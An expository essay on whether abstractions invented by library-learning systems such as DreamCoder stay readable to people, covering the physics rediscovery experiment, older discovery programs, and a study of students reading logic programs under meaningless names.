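# Whether machine-invented abstractions stay readable in domains people do not understand

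## What an invented abstraction is and what it means to read one

Library learning is a form of machine learning in which a system solves many small tasks by writing programs, then turns the parts those programs share into new named functions. The system learns written definitions that people can print out and study, whereas a neural network stores what it has learned in large arrays of numbers. *DreamCoder* (Ellis, Wong and colleagues, 2020) presents the best-known library-learning system as a way to grow knowledge that is "naturally interpretable" by people. Whether that description holds depends on what one means by interpretable and on what the reader already knows.

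### Programs, primitives and libraries

A program is a series of instructions precise enough for a machine to carry out. Every program is built from primitives, the basic operations that a system starts with and does not define. For a program that handles lists of numbers, the primitives might include adding two numbers, taking the first element of a list and testing whether a list is empty. A small set of primitives can in principle express every task in a domain, but programs that use only primitives grow long. Programmers therefore write a useful piece once, name it, and from then on write only the name. A named piece like this is an abstraction, and a collection of them is a library. Abstractions can call earlier ones, so a library usually has layers.

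*Knowledge Refactoring for Inductive Program Synthesis* (Dumančić, Guns and Cropper, 2020) illustrates the saving with toy bricks. Using only short and long bricks, one arcade takes 29 pieces and another takes 18. When ready-made parts such as a pillar are also available, the same arcades take 7 and 11. Unfolding reverses this process by replacing each invented name with its definition, including any invented names inside that definition, until only primitives remain. This changes how much there is to read but not what the program does.

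While learning to process lists, DreamCoder built a function that keeps only the elements of a list that pass a test. It used that function to define the largest element of a list, and used the largest element to define the *n*th largest. It could then sort a list by collecting the *n*th largest element for *n* = 1, 2, 3 and so on. The sorting program takes five function calls when written with the library and 32 when unfolded into primitives. Ellis and colleagues call the unfolded version "long and cryptic".

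Learning systems based on logic have their own version of this. Inductive logic programming, which Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, survey, starts from examples and from background knowledge, a stock of facts and relations that the user supplies, and searches for rules that explain the examples. Sometimes the learner introduces a relation that was not in the background knowledge, a step that researchers call predicate invention. The standard illustration, which Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, repeat, concerns family trees. A learner that has only the relations "mother" and "father" must define "grandparent". It can do so compactly by inventing a relation, with a placeholder name such as "inv":

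- A is a grandparent of B if inv(A, C) and inv(C, B) both hold for some person C.
- inv(A, B) holds if A is the mother of B, or if A is the father of B.

Anyone who speaks English can see that "inv" means "parent", but the learner did not supply that word. DreamCoder doesn't name its abstractions either. People who already knew the operations supplied the familiar labels in accounts of its library, such as "filter" and "maximum". But *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that older predicate invention usually produced intermediate relations that often had no clear meaning.

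### One cycle of DreamCoder

DreamCoder receives a set of tasks, each specified by a few examples. One task might show that [1 2 3] becomes [2 4 6] and [4 3 4] becomes [8 6 8], which a person would describe as "double each element". Another might show that [1 2 3] becomes [0 1 2], or "subtract one from each element". The system gets only the examples, not these descriptions. It then cycles through three phases, two of which its designers named after sleep.

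In the waking phase, the system searches for programs that solve each task. It tries candidates starting with those that a neural network rates as most likely for the task, and runs each to see whether it reproduces the examples. For every task, it keeps up to five of the best programs that work. Early solutions are clumsy because the system has only primitives to build from. For example, the program for doubling each element of a list returns an empty list if the list is empty. Otherwise, it adds the first element to itself and puts the result in front of whatever the same program returns for the rest of the list. The program for subtracting one is the same, except that it subtracts one from the first element instead of doubling it.

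The abstraction phase looks for what such programs have in common. This is harder than finding a repeated stretch of text, because the part that differs sits inside the part that is shared. The system has to rewrite both programs, without changing what they do, until the common part stands free with a gap where the differing operation was. Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021), in *DreamCoder*, the later conference paper on the system, print the code and put the number of possible rewritings at about 10<sup>14</sup> for each program. Listing them one by one would take centuries. DreamCoder instead packs them into a graph of about a million nodes, in which rewritings share their common pieces, and builds that graph in minutes. One of the rewritings exposes this function:

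- Given an operation *f* and a list: if the list is empty, return an empty list; otherwise apply *f* to the first element, and put the result in front of whatever this function returns for *f* and the rest of the list.

Programmers call this abstraction map, and it is one of their basic tools. With map in the library, doubling becomes "map, with the operation *z* + *z*" and subtracting one becomes "map, with the operation *z* − 1". Later programs can call map as if it were a primitive.

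The last phase, called dreaming, trains the network that guides the search. A typical domain has only 100 to 200 tasks, too few to train a large network, so the system assembles random programs from its current library, runs them to produce made-up tasks, and trains the network to predict a solution from the task. In the 2020 version, half of the training material comes from these made-up tasks and half from tasks the system solved in the waking phase. A richer library produces richer training material, and a better-trained network helps the system solve more tasks in the next waking phase, which gives the abstraction phase more programs to work on.

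A learned library can help a machine solve problems even if no one understands it. Ellis and colleagues report that DreamCoder solved 3.7% of 108 text-editing problems from a program-synthesis competition before learning and 79.6% after, with ten minutes allowed for each. The library makes solutions shorter and so easier to find, and the trained network directs the search to likely programs first.

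### What the objective counts

Many rewritings are possible, and each offers different candidates for the library, so the system needs a rule for choosing. DreamCoder prefers the library that gives the shortest total description: the size of the library, plus the size of all the programs once the system has rewritten them with that library. In symbols, the abstraction phase looks for the library *L* that minimises

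−log P(*L*) + Σ<sub>*x*</sub> min<sub>*ρ*</sub> ( −log [ P(*x* | *ρ*) · P(*ρ* | *L*) ] )

Here *x* runs over the tasks, and *ρ* over the rewritten forms of the program that solved *x*. The logarithms turn probabilities into lengths. Something with a probability of one in eight takes three binary digits to specify, and less probable things take more. P(*L*) falls as the definitions in the library get longer, and P(*ρ* | *L*) falls as the program written with that library gets longer. P(*x* | *ρ*) depends on whether the program solves the task. For tasks given as inputs and outputs, it is 1 if the program succeeds and 0 if it fails, so a program that fails is assigned an infinite length.

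A simpler count shows the trade-off. Suppose that a fragment of size *s* occurs in *n* places, that a call to the new function has size *c*, and that the definition costs *d*. The gain from adding the function is

*n*(*s* − *c*) − *d*

With *s* = 10, *c* = 3, *d* = 10 and *n* = 2, the gain is 2 × 7 − 10 = 4, so the function is worth adding. With a single use the gain would be −3, so the system would do better to leave the fragment in place. With ten uses the gain would be 60. This calculation is a simplified form of the one in Stitch, which takes the size of all programs before rewriting, then subtracts their size afterwards and the size of the new definition. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduced Stitch as a faster library learner.

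One can try this on map. If every written symbol except the brackets counts as one, the published programs for doubling and for subtracting one have 17 and 16 symbols. After rewriting, they have 6 each and the definition of map has 17, so the total drops from 33 to 29. DreamCoder's own measure weighs symbols by probability, so its figures would differ. The saving on two tasks is slight, but each further task of the same kind saves about ten more symbols, because the definition is counted only once.

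No term in this objective measures whether a person can read the result. In the version that Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, the library term depends only on the total size of the definitions, and the remaining additions concern the weights that set how often the system should use each function. Map came out readable because a short description of these tasks happened to use a function that programmers had already found useful, but the objective does not guarantee this. In the example that Bowers and colleagues use to introduce Stitch, three short arithmetic programs share a pattern, and the best abstraction by their measure is "three plus the product of two numbers". It is easy to follow but corresponds to no concept that people already have. Bowers and colleagues also note that what makes an abstraction good depends on the application. Stitch accepts measures other than compression,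 but someone would first have to specify how to compute readability before Stitch could use it.

Research on ordinary software offers a partial exception. *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that the shortest code can be incomprehensible, as in contests to write the shortest possible Perl program. The paper therefore measures description length with a language model, so that code the model can predict easily counts as short. Four judges compared pairs of rewritten programs for 19 problems, and this measure agreed with their preferences better than a plain count of symbols did, although the plain count also did reasonably well. The study is weak evidence about readability because the judges, though unaware of the scores, were co-authors of the paper, and their instructions put reusability first and listed readability further down. The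 method also may not carry over to an unfamiliar domain, meaning a subject for which readers have no ready concepts or vocabulary. Code is easy for a language model to predict when it resembles code that people have written, and there may be little such code in an unfamiliar domain.

People may not choose abstractions by this rule either. The standard measure is calculated from programs already written. Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning*, argue from experiments on pattern building that people keep the pieces they expect to need in future tasks. A library optimal for past programs can therefore differ from the one a person would have built from the same primitives.

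### Three senses of readable

Researchers can mean at least three things when they call an invented abstraction readable, and evidence for one is often treated as evidence for another.

A reader can *trace* the definition by taking an input and following the steps to work out the output. Research on teaching programming treats tracing as a separate skill. *Counting the Trees in the Forest* (2025) distinguishes it from explaining, in which students say in plain language what the code is for. A patient student can trace a program without being able to explain it.

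A reader can *recognize* an abstraction as a concept they already have, as programmers do with map and English speakers do with "inv". Recognition is quick, and it lets the reader use what they already know about the concept. Someone who sees that "inv" means "parent" immediately knows that nobody is their own parent and that parents are older than their children, though the definition mentions neither. But recognition only works if the reader already has the concept, and readers have no existing concept for "three plus the product of two numbers".

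Finally, a reader can *use* the abstraction correctly on new cases. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) defines comprehensibility in this sense, as the average accuracy with which people from a given group can apply a program to new material after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. The paper measures recognition separately, as the proportion of cases in which people give the correct familiar name to a relation they have seen only under a meaningless name. An experiment can therefore find that people use a rule well but cannot name it, or the reverse.

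The distinction between a written result and a usable one predates library learning. Muggleton and colleagues take it from Donald Michie, who in 1988 set out increasingly strict criteria for machine learning. His "strong" criterion requires a system to state what it has learned in symbols. His "ultra-strong" criterion also requires the system to teach it to people, who must then perform better than people who studied the data alone. DreamCoder's library meets the strong criterion by construction, but only tests with readers can show whether it meets the ultra-strong one.

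The same paper calls a symbol *public* for a group if it belongs to the background knowledge of every member, and *private* otherwise. "Father" is public for almost any group, while a relation labelled "q1", with no further explanation, is private for everyone. The name of a chemical reaction may be public among chemists but private among their students.

An invented symbol starts out private, since the system has only just coined it. What a reader learns by unfolding it depends on the symbols underneath. In the grandparent example, "inv" unfolds in one step into "mother" and "father", and from these familiar words the reader can usually work out that it means "parent". If we replace "mother" and "father" with "q1" and "q2", the rules keep the same structure and tracing still works. Given a list of which pairs stand in q1 and which in q2, a reader can determine whether "inv" holds for any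 pair. But unfolding ends at q1 and q2, so the reader can't learn from it what the relation is. Some cases fall in between. The primitives may be ordinary arithmetic, public to every educated reader, while the quantities that go into them come from a field that nobody understands well. The reader then understands how to multiply two quantities but not why those two are being multiplied.

### The comparison with a neural network

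Written abstractions are usually called readable in comparison with neural networks. A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives, giving more weight to some than to others, and passes a number on. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are right. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how the models learn but not what they learn.

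A neural network stores what it has learned as a neural representation, which consists of patterns of numbers rather than written definitions. In general, no single unit stands for a single concept. Researchers have known since the 1980s that a network can spread one concept over many units and that one unit can take part in several concepts. A common working assumption is that a concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal activity, meaning a particular mixture of many units. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network represents more concepts than it has units by letting these mixtures overlap. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) counts superposition as a significant obstacle to interpreting networks. For a related reason, Dumančić and colleagues restrict their method to symbolic learners. They argue that knowledge must be stored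 explicitly before it can be restructured, and that other learners "dissipate knowledge in the parameters".

Like a library, a network consists of exact calculations that a person with enough time could trace by hand, so it would count as readable if reading only meant tracing. But a network lacks a library's named pieces, which have fixed boundaries and are each defined once, so that a reader can study them separately and then rely on them wherever their names recur. Researchers can try to recover such pieces from a trained network, but they then have to show that the network uses them. A library doesn't need this check because the definitions a reader studies are the code that runs.

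DreamCoder's best-known successes, including its rediscovery of physical laws, do not show how much this advantage matters, because the people who read the results already knew the laws. They could recognize the abstractions, so they had little need to rely on tracing alone. The harder case is an abstraction that matches no existing human concept, and whose name, and perhaps the symbols in its definition, have meaning only within the system. Can people learn to use such an abstraction correctly, or can they only trace it? If they can only trace it, does a written definition give them anything they could not get from a neural network?

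## Why rediscovered laws were easy to read

DreamCoder's best-known readable abstractions come from an experiment in school physics. Ellis and colleagues took 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from "cheat sheets", the summaries students use to revise for Advanced Placement exams in American high schools and for the MCAT, the entrance exam for medical schools. For each law, DreamCoder received numerical examples that obeyed the equation and had to write a program that fitted them. After eight cycles it had learned 93% of the laws, and its library contained functions that any physicist would know. The library was readable partly because of the algorithm, and partly because of what people put into the experiment and what they printed beside the results.

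### From lists to laws

Many of these laws involve vectors, quantities such as force or velocity that have a direction as well as a size. Ellis and colleagues gave DreamCoder no operations on vectors. It started from 15 primitives (Chaudhuri, 2025, *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis*): six operations on lists, the empty list, addition, subtraction, multiplication, division, powers, and the numbers 0, 1 and π. One of the list operations, zip, applies an operation to each pair of matching elements in two lists, so zipping [1 2 3] and [4 5 6] with addition gives [5 7 9]. Another, fold, combines the elements of a list one after another into a single value, so folding [1 2 3] with addition, starting from 0, gives 6.

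DreamCoder first built operations on vectors, such as adding two of them or finding a vector's length. It then used these to capture patterns that several laws share. Newton's law gives the gravitational force between two masses, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force between two charges:

*F* = *G* *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>  and  *F* = *k* *q*<sub>1</sub>*q*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup>

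Here *r* is the distance between the two objects, and *G* and *k* are constants of nature. Both laws multiply two quantities and divide by the square of a distance. DreamCoder's library holds this pattern as one function, *ab*/|*v*|<sup>2</sup>, where |*v*| is the length of the vector from one object to the other. Another function, a quadratic in time, describes both the flight of a projectile and the angle of a rotating body.

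Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2021) report that DreamCoder solved 56 of the 60 tasks (93.3%) in the best of five runs and 84.3% on average. They argue that anyone looking for the best library should use the run that solves the most tasks. DreamCoder's predecessor, EC<sup>2</sup>, extracts shared fragments from programs without first rewriting the programs to expose them. It solved 86.6% of the tasks in the best of three runs and 81.1% on average, so a simpler way of making abstractions was enough for most of these laws.

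Ellis and colleagues also tested whether DreamCoder could invent the list operations themselves. They gave it a dozen primitives from the 1959 version of Lisp, a general way for a function to call itself, and 20 beginner programming exercises. They ran it without its neural network because so few problems are not enough to learn from. After about five days on 64 processors, it had solved all 20 exercises and built a library of 11 functions. It invented fold first, then unfold, which does the reverse and builds a list from a starting value. It defined the other recursive functions in terms of these two. For instance, the length of a list is a fold that adds one for each element, and counting up to a number is an unfold. Programmers already knew that fold and unfold could play this role, and they call this style "origami programming".

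With the same exercises, EC<sup>2</sup> produced 14 functions that were less general, did not find the origami style, and failed on the harder tasks, which require going through two lists together. Familiar tasks and primitives therefore do not guarantee a familiar library. The method of abstraction also matters, and that part of the result is due to DreamCoder.

### What people supplied

The abstraction phase keeps whatever many programs have in common, and programs for school laws share the ideas that school physics teaches repeatedly. A cheat sheet contains relationships that teachers and examiners have selected as short, general and worth memorizing, so a system that compresses one is likely to end up with parts that its readers once had to learn. Sixty equations from an obscure branch of engineering might have compressed just as well but produced functions that few people would recognize.

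People also chose the variables. The examples for a law are numbers simulated from its equation, so they contain the quantities that belong in it. The examples for gravitation give masses and positions, so nobody had to discover that the temperature or colour of the objects is irrelevant. This helps the reader as much as the machine, because someone who knows that a function takes two masses and a distance will suspect gravitation before reading the definition.

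The format of the data matters too. Ellis and colleagues represented each vector as a list of numbers, one for each direction in space, so adding two vectors takes a single zip. Describing each vector by its length and angles would have been equally correct, but addition would then have required trigonometry, and the starting primitives include no trigonometric functions. Vector addition is a short program, and so a likely abstraction, partly because people had already chosen a format that makes it short.

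In the units that most laboratories use, the gravitational constant *G* is about 6.67 × 10<sup>−11</sup> and Coulomb's constant *k* is about 8.99 × 10<sup>9</sup>. A program that can start only from 0, 1 and π would need a long calculation to produce either number. Ellis and colleagues used Planck units, which physicists define so that several constants of nature, including these two, equal 1. Both constants then drop out, and the laws of Newton and Coulomb become the same expression, *ab*/|*v*|<sup>2</sup>. The resemblance is real, and physicists noticed it long ago, but the units removed everything that could have hidden it from a system that counts symbols.

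### A function without its label

Readers got further help from the labels that people printed beside the invented functions. Here is a function from the physics library with its label removed and its code in simpler notation:

*f*(*p*, *q*) = fold(add, start from 0, zip(multiply, *p*, *q*))

Anyone who has followed the descriptions of zip and fold can trace the function. For *p* = [1 2 3] and *q* = [4 5 6], zip gives [4 10 18], and fold adds these numbers to give 32. But a reader who can trace these steps may still not know what the function is for.

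The label in the published diagram is "dot product". A reader who has studied vectors may have recognized this without help. That reader will also know that the dot product is zero when two vectors are at right angles, and that the dot product of a force and a displacement is the work done by the force. Neither fact is in the definition. A reader who has never met the dot product can still calculate 32, but cannot tell from the code why anyone would want it.

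The same problem can arise in a domain that everybody knows. Ellis, Morales and colleagues, in *Learning Libraries of Subroutines for Neurally–Guided Bayesian Program Induction*, the 2018 paper on EC<sup>2</sup>, print a text-editing function that the machine calls only "f1". It takes a text *s* and a character *c*, and goes through the text from the last character to the first while keeping a working copy, which starts out as the whole of *s*. At each character it does one of two things:

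- If the character is *c*, it replaces the working copy with *s* minus its first character.
- Otherwise, it removes the first character of the working copy.

Suppose that *s* is "Ada Byron" and *c* is a space. The function removes one character for each of the five letters in "Byron", but at the space it discards that work and resets the copy to "da Byron". It then removes one character for each of the three letters in "Ada", which leaves "Byron". The purpose is obvious from the paper's label, which describes the function as dropping characters from *s* until it reaches *c*. Without the label, a reader has to notice that the number of characters before the space determines how many the function removes after the reset. Few people would see the purpose at a glance, even though every operation is elementary and the domain is ordinary text. Tracing the definition does settle two details that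 the label leaves open. The function also drops *c* itself, and it returns an empty text if *c* never occurs.

In the diagram of the showpiece library that Chaudhuri prints, some functions have familiar names, such as "add vectors" and "inverse square", but others are labelled only with formulas, such as "*ab* − *cd*", "*ab*/2" and "2*a*/*b*". A mathematician may recognize *ab* − *cd* as the determinant of a two-by-two table of numbers, but other readers will see two products and a subtraction. In a drawing experiment, Ellis and colleagues found functions for polygons, circles and spirals. They also found routines that they labelled "s-curve" and "arc" and described as possibly "less interpretable", although the system used them in many drawings.

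Recognizing a pattern can also mislead a reader. In an experiment on text patterns, DreamCoder learned from strings such as -00:16:05.9 and -00:33:24.7, which most readers would take for negative times in hours, minutes and seconds. The pattern it learned also produced -00:93:53.2, in which the minutes exceed 60. The pattern therefore captured the arrangement of digits and punctuation but not the limit of 60, which a reader who named it "time" would wrongly assume it included.

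### BACON, AM and Eureqa

Researchers have argued over such help since the first discovery programs. Ellis and colleagues say that earlier work on inferring laws from data motivated their physics experiment, and BACON is the classic example. Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and their colleagues developed this series of programs, which looked for quantities that stay constant across a table of measurements. When two columns of numbers rise together, BACON tries their ratio. When one rises as the other falls, it tries their product. Modern figures for three planets show how this leads to Kepler's third law, with the distance *D* from the Sun measured in Earth distances and the period *P* in years:

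| Planet | *D* | *P* | *D*/*P* | *D*<sup>2</sup>/*P* | *D*<sup>3</sup>/*P*<sup>2</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

Distance (*D*) and period (*P*) rise together, so the program forms *D*/*P*. This ratio falls as *D* rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets *D*<sup>2</sup>/*P*. *D*<sup>2</sup>/*P* rises as *D*/*P* falls, so the program multiplies those and gets *D*<sup>3</sup>/*P*<sup>2</sup>, which is constant.

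In a 1992 critique of research on analogy and perception, David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected that the hard part was over before BACON began, because the program received a table containing only the relevant quantities. Kepler had to work out which quantities to compare and free himself from older ideas about how the heavens ought to be arranged. This took him years, and they doubted that he would have needed so long if he had started with BACON's table. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* defends BACON on other grounds, arguing that it mattered mainly because it showed that explicit steps could account for part of scientific discovery, and that rediscovering the laws was secondary. This is a fair defence of BACON as a model of discovery, but it doesn't address readability. Nothing in *D*<sup>3</sup>/*P*<sup>2</sup> marks it as more meaningful than another product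 of powers. Readers could see its importance at once because they had already learned Kepler's law.

Douglas Lenat's AM, a program from the 1970s, generated concepts as well as relationships between them. It began with about a hundred elementary concepts, such as sets and lists, and many rules of thumb for modifying concepts and judging how interesting they were. From these it reached numbers, multiplication and primes. In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's descriptions of AM with what the program did. They found that the two differed, and that important steps, including the one that led to numbers, relied on special procedures that the descriptions left unclear. Readers therefore could not tell how much of the mathematics AM had found and how much Lenat had prepared.

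Lenat and John Seely Brown offered an explanation the same year, in a paper on why AM and its successor "appear to work". AM wrote each concept as a short Lisp program and made small changes to it. They attributed much of AM's success to Lisp, which is so close to mathematics that a small change to a short program often yields another meaningful mathematical concept. Once definitions grew longer, such changes rarely produced anything of interest. This explanation is also relevant to DreamCoder's recursion experiment. Programmers developed the idioms of list processing while working with Lisp and its descendants, so a system that starts from Lisp's primitives starts close to where those programmers did.

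In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson recorded the motion of pendulums and oscillating carts, and their program, later known as Eureqa, searched for quantities that stay constant during the motion. It found expressions for energy and related quantities, which Schmidt and Lipson presented as discovery without prior knowledge of physics. Such a search must reject trivial constants such as sin<sup>2</sup>*θ* + cos<sup>2</sup>*θ*, which equals 1 whatever the pendulum does. The program therefore scored each candidate by how well it predicted the relations between the variables' rates of change. Christopher Hillar and Friedrich Sommer replied in a 2012 comment that this scoring implicitly used equations of classical mechanics, so the search did rely on prior physics. If they are right, physicists could read the results easily in part because the program was searching for the kind of expression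 that physicists write.

### Event primitives from compression

The same issue arises outside science. In 1972 the AI researcher Roger Schank proposed that a small set of primitive actions underlies the meaning of all sentences about events. The set included ATRANS (transfer of possession), PTRANS (change of place), MTRANS (transfer of information) and INGEST (taking something into the body). Critics called it arbitrary. In *Do Neurons Dream of Primitive Operators?* (March 2026), Balogh adapted DreamCoder's method to descriptions of events and reported that these four primitives emerge "through compression pressure alone".

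The system represents an event as two lists of facts, one for before and one for after. When John gives Mary a book, the fact (John, has, book) disappears and (Mary, has, book) appears. The learner begins with four general operators, which add a fact, remove a fact, change a value, or move a property from one owner to another. When it often uses the same operator with the same relation, it creates a version of the operator with that relation built in. For example, if it often moves the property "has", it creates MOVE_PROP_has. Defining this version adds 5 units to the description and each use saves one, so with 110 such events in the data it saves far more than it adds.

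Balogh judged success by matching the operators to Schank's primitives: MOVE_PROP_has to ATRANS, CHANGE_location to PTRANS, SET_knows to MTRANS and SET_consumed to INGEST. The matches look convincing because the operators' names contain English words that were already in the data. Balogh generated the events from 14 templates and assigned most of them in advance to Schank's categories. Giving, selling, donating and stealing, for example, all counted as ATRANS. The learner was almost certain to produce an operator for "has" because so many events changed who has what. If the data had used "r1" in place of "has", compression would have produced the same operator under the name MOVE_PROP_r1, and readers would have had to work out from the events what r1 meant.

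Balogh anticipates the objection that the method just groups events by relation, and replies that an operator survives only if it saves more description than it adds. This is true, but the test selects relations that occur often enough to justify a separate operator. It cannot show that the learner formed the idea of possession, because a person had already put that idea into the notation. The matching is also loose. Balogh stresses that possession moves from giver to receiver, whereas information spreads because the teller still knows it. But on everyday events he matches ATRANS to SET_has, which only adds a fact and takes nothing from anyone.

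The tests on everyday events are more informative because people who were not following Schank wrote the events. Balogh took 2,000 events from ATOMIC, a collection of commonsense knowledge, and 2,000 from GLUCOSE, a collection of explanations for events in short stories. His version of Schank's system, which includes seven of the eleven primitives, covered 9.9% of the ATOMIC events and 31.3% of the GLUCOSE events. The learned libraries covered every event, but so did the four general operators before any learning. The most common learned operators for ATOMIC concern what people want, how they feel and what they are like. Here too, the words "wants", "feels" and "is" came from Balogh's program for converting ATOMIC into lists of facts.

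Balogh's figures give little support for his claim that the transfer of libraries between the two collections is evidence that the operators are universal. Describing an average ATOMIC event takes 35.7 bits with either the library learned from GLUCOSE or the four general operators, and 35.0 bits with the library learned from ATOMIC itself. Transfer in the other direction gives a small gain, from 33.6 bits per GLUCOSE event with the general operators to 33.1 with the library learned from ATOMIC. The study does show that compression can sort events by the relations in a given notation, and that Schank's list leaves out most of everyday mental life. But its success at rediscovery depends largely on a vocabulary and a table of matches that one person supplied.

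### Laws altered so that memory cannot help

Language models also make rediscovery harder to test, because a model trained on physics textbooks may reproduce Newton's law when given masses and distances, without discovering anything from the data. Researchers have therefore built benchmarks in which the textbook equation is the wrong answer. *LLM-SRBench* (2025) takes a standard collection of 100 physics equations and rewrites them in less common forms. For example, one could solve the law of gravitation for the distance between two masses when the force is known, which changes how the formula looks but not the physics.

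*LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) tests a new method on the benchmark and reports that 111 of the benchmark's 239 problems are rewritten equations. The other 128 combine established terms from chemistry, biology, physics and materials science with invented ones. A language model proposes the terms, and each combined equation must then pass checks that it can be solved numerically, is new in its context and is plausible to experts. The benchmark scores both how well an answer fits the numbers and whether it has the right symbolic form. NewtonBench, another recent benchmark, alters the laws of physics themselves, as if gravity weakened with some power of distance other than the square.

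These changes make it harder for a machine to succeed by memory, but they leave most of the reader's advantages in place. *LLM-SRBench* describes the scientific setting of every rewritten problem and gives the names and meanings of the variables. A chemist who reads an unfamiliar equation for a reaction rate still knows what concentration and temperature are. The plausibility check also favours invented terms that experts can make sense of, so it is most likely to remove the terms least like existing science. A high score would show that a system can find an equation it has not memorized, but not that people could read an equation whose variables mean nothing to them.

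### What a known answer can establish

Defenders of rediscovery have a good reply to many of these objections. Researchers need problems with known answers to test whether a learner works. When DreamCoder fails on 4 of 60 laws, everyone can agree that it failed, because the laws are on the cheat sheet. If it produced a function that nobody understood, a critic could call it an accident and a supporter could call it a discovery, and there would be little basis for settling the disagreement. Every test also requires people to choose some variables and notation, so those choices alone cannot disqualify a result.

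The reply works as a defence of rediscovery as a test of search. The physics experiment shows that a system with list operations and arithmetic can build vector algebra when the tasks require it, and then use it to find laws that would otherwise be long programs. The recursion experiment shows that a better method of abstraction can find more general functions from the same material. Neither result was obvious in advance, and they give some reason to expect that useful structure in other subjects will also appear as short, reusable definitions.

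Rediscovered laws are weak evidence about whether people can read machine-invented abstractions in domains they do not understand. Each law on the cheat sheet is there because people found it, understood it and taught it to others, so the sample excludes any relationship that people could not understand. The people who named the functions also already knew the answers, and a reader without that knowledge might get no further than calculating 32 from two lists.

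Readability tests other than rediscovery can also have known answers. Muggleton and colleagues use a kind of test in which people apply a program to new material. Running the program shows whether their answers are right, even if no human concept corresponds to the program.

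## Experiments in which readers had no familiar names

Researchers can measure readability with Donald Michie's ultra-strong criterion, which compares people who study what a system has learned with people who study only the data. According to Muggleton and colleagues, most modern machine learning meets only his weak criterion, which requires a system to predict better as it receives more data. They knew of no earlier attempt to show that any system met the ultra-strong criterion.

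Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022), in *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, write the comparison as a subtraction:

*E*<sub>ex</sub> = *C*<sub>ex</sub> − *C*<sub>h</sub>

Here *C*<sub>h</sub> is the average accuracy on new cases of people who have briefly studied some examples, and *C*<sub>ex</sub> is the average accuracy on new cases of people who have studied an explanation based on what a machine learned from the same examples. If *C*<sub>ex</sub> − *C*<sub>h</sub> is positive, the explanation helped. The difference can also be zero or negative, so even an explanation written in flawless logic can leave readers no more accurate, or less accurate, than the examples would have.

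### Family relations under meaningless names

In April 2016, 78 cognitive science students at the University of Osnabrück read short logic programs that defined four family relations: grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. All of them had taken a course in Prolog, the language the programs were written in. Every program called its relation "p". For some students, the rest of the program used the familiar words "father" and "mother" and people's first names. The others saw "q1" and "q2" in place of "father" and "mother", and two-letter codes in place of the first names. Each student saw two of the four programs with an extra relation, "p1", which meant "parent" and served as an invented predicate, and the other two without it.

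Without p1, the program for great-grandparent needs eight rules, one for every possible sequence of three fathers and mothers. With p1, it needs three:

- p(X, Y) holds if p1(X, U), p1(U, Z) and p1(Z, Y) all hold for some U and Z.
- p1(X, Y) holds if X is the father of Y.
- p1(X, Y) holds if X is the mother of Y.

The students answered seven questions about each program. In five they had to say whether p held between two given people, and in two they had to say which people it held for. They also had to give p a meaningful name, some before the questions and some after. The table gives the average scores out of 7 and the size of each program, counted as the number of times a relation or a variable occurs in it.

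| Relation | Size without p1 | Size with p1 | Score of students who named p correctly | Score of students who named p wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 18 | 21 | 6.68 (28 students) | 5.15 (46 students) |
| Grandparent | 36 | 21 | 6.56 (50 students) | 5.04 (23 students) |
| Great-grandparent | 96 | 24 | 6.76 (54 students) | 5.78 (18 students) |
| Ancestor | 30 | 27 | 5.75 (32 students) | 3.08 (39 students) |

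Students who recognized the relation did better on all four programs. Guessing every answer would give an average score of 3, because five of the questions had two possible answers and the other two had four. On the first three programs, students who gave the wrong name still scored well above that. Some of them had partly recognized the relation (a common wrong name for grandparent was "grandfather"), but they evidently got many answers by working through the rules.

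On the ancestor program, students who gave the wrong name did no better than guessing. The program defines an ancestor as a parent or a parent of an ancestor, so the definition refers to itself. To trace it, a reader has to go through the same rules repeatedly and remember where each round started. Length is unlikely to explain the difficulty, because the program is only slightly longer than the others with p1 and is shorter than two of them without it. Fatigue may have contributed, because every student read this program last.

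The gap in scores doesn't prove that having a name helps, because good students may be better both at tracing rules and at recognizing what the rules define. Muggleton and colleagues expected students who had to think of a name first to do better on the questions, but they generally didn't. In a pilot with 16 computer science students in London, some wrote meaningful names beside the symbols before answering, without being told to. People seem to look for a familiar concept when they can, but telling them to look for one doesn't ensure that they find it.

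The invented relation cut the great-grandparent program to a quarter of its size, a large improvement by the standards of library learning. But scores rose only among students whose program used meaningless names and who answered the questions before naming the relation. The evidence for that rise was weak (*p* = 0.09, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 9% of the time).

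The grandfather program is a poor test of invented relations for another reason. In the paper's printed rules, the version without p1 covers a father's father and a mother's father. In the version with p1, p(X, Y) holds if X is a parent of Y's father, which includes the father's mother and leaves out the mother's father. If the students saw the rules in that form, the two versions defined different relations, and "grandfather" was the wrong name for one of them.

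Familiar words raised the average score on all four programs, though the effect was statistically clear only for the grandfather program. But most students who saw "q1" and "q2" still described the relations in family terms, and only some gave abstract descriptions such as "X and Y are connected via an internode". The experiment removed the labels from concepts that every student already had, so it mainly tested whether people can recognize a familiar concept without its name.

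### A chemistry with the structure of a family tree

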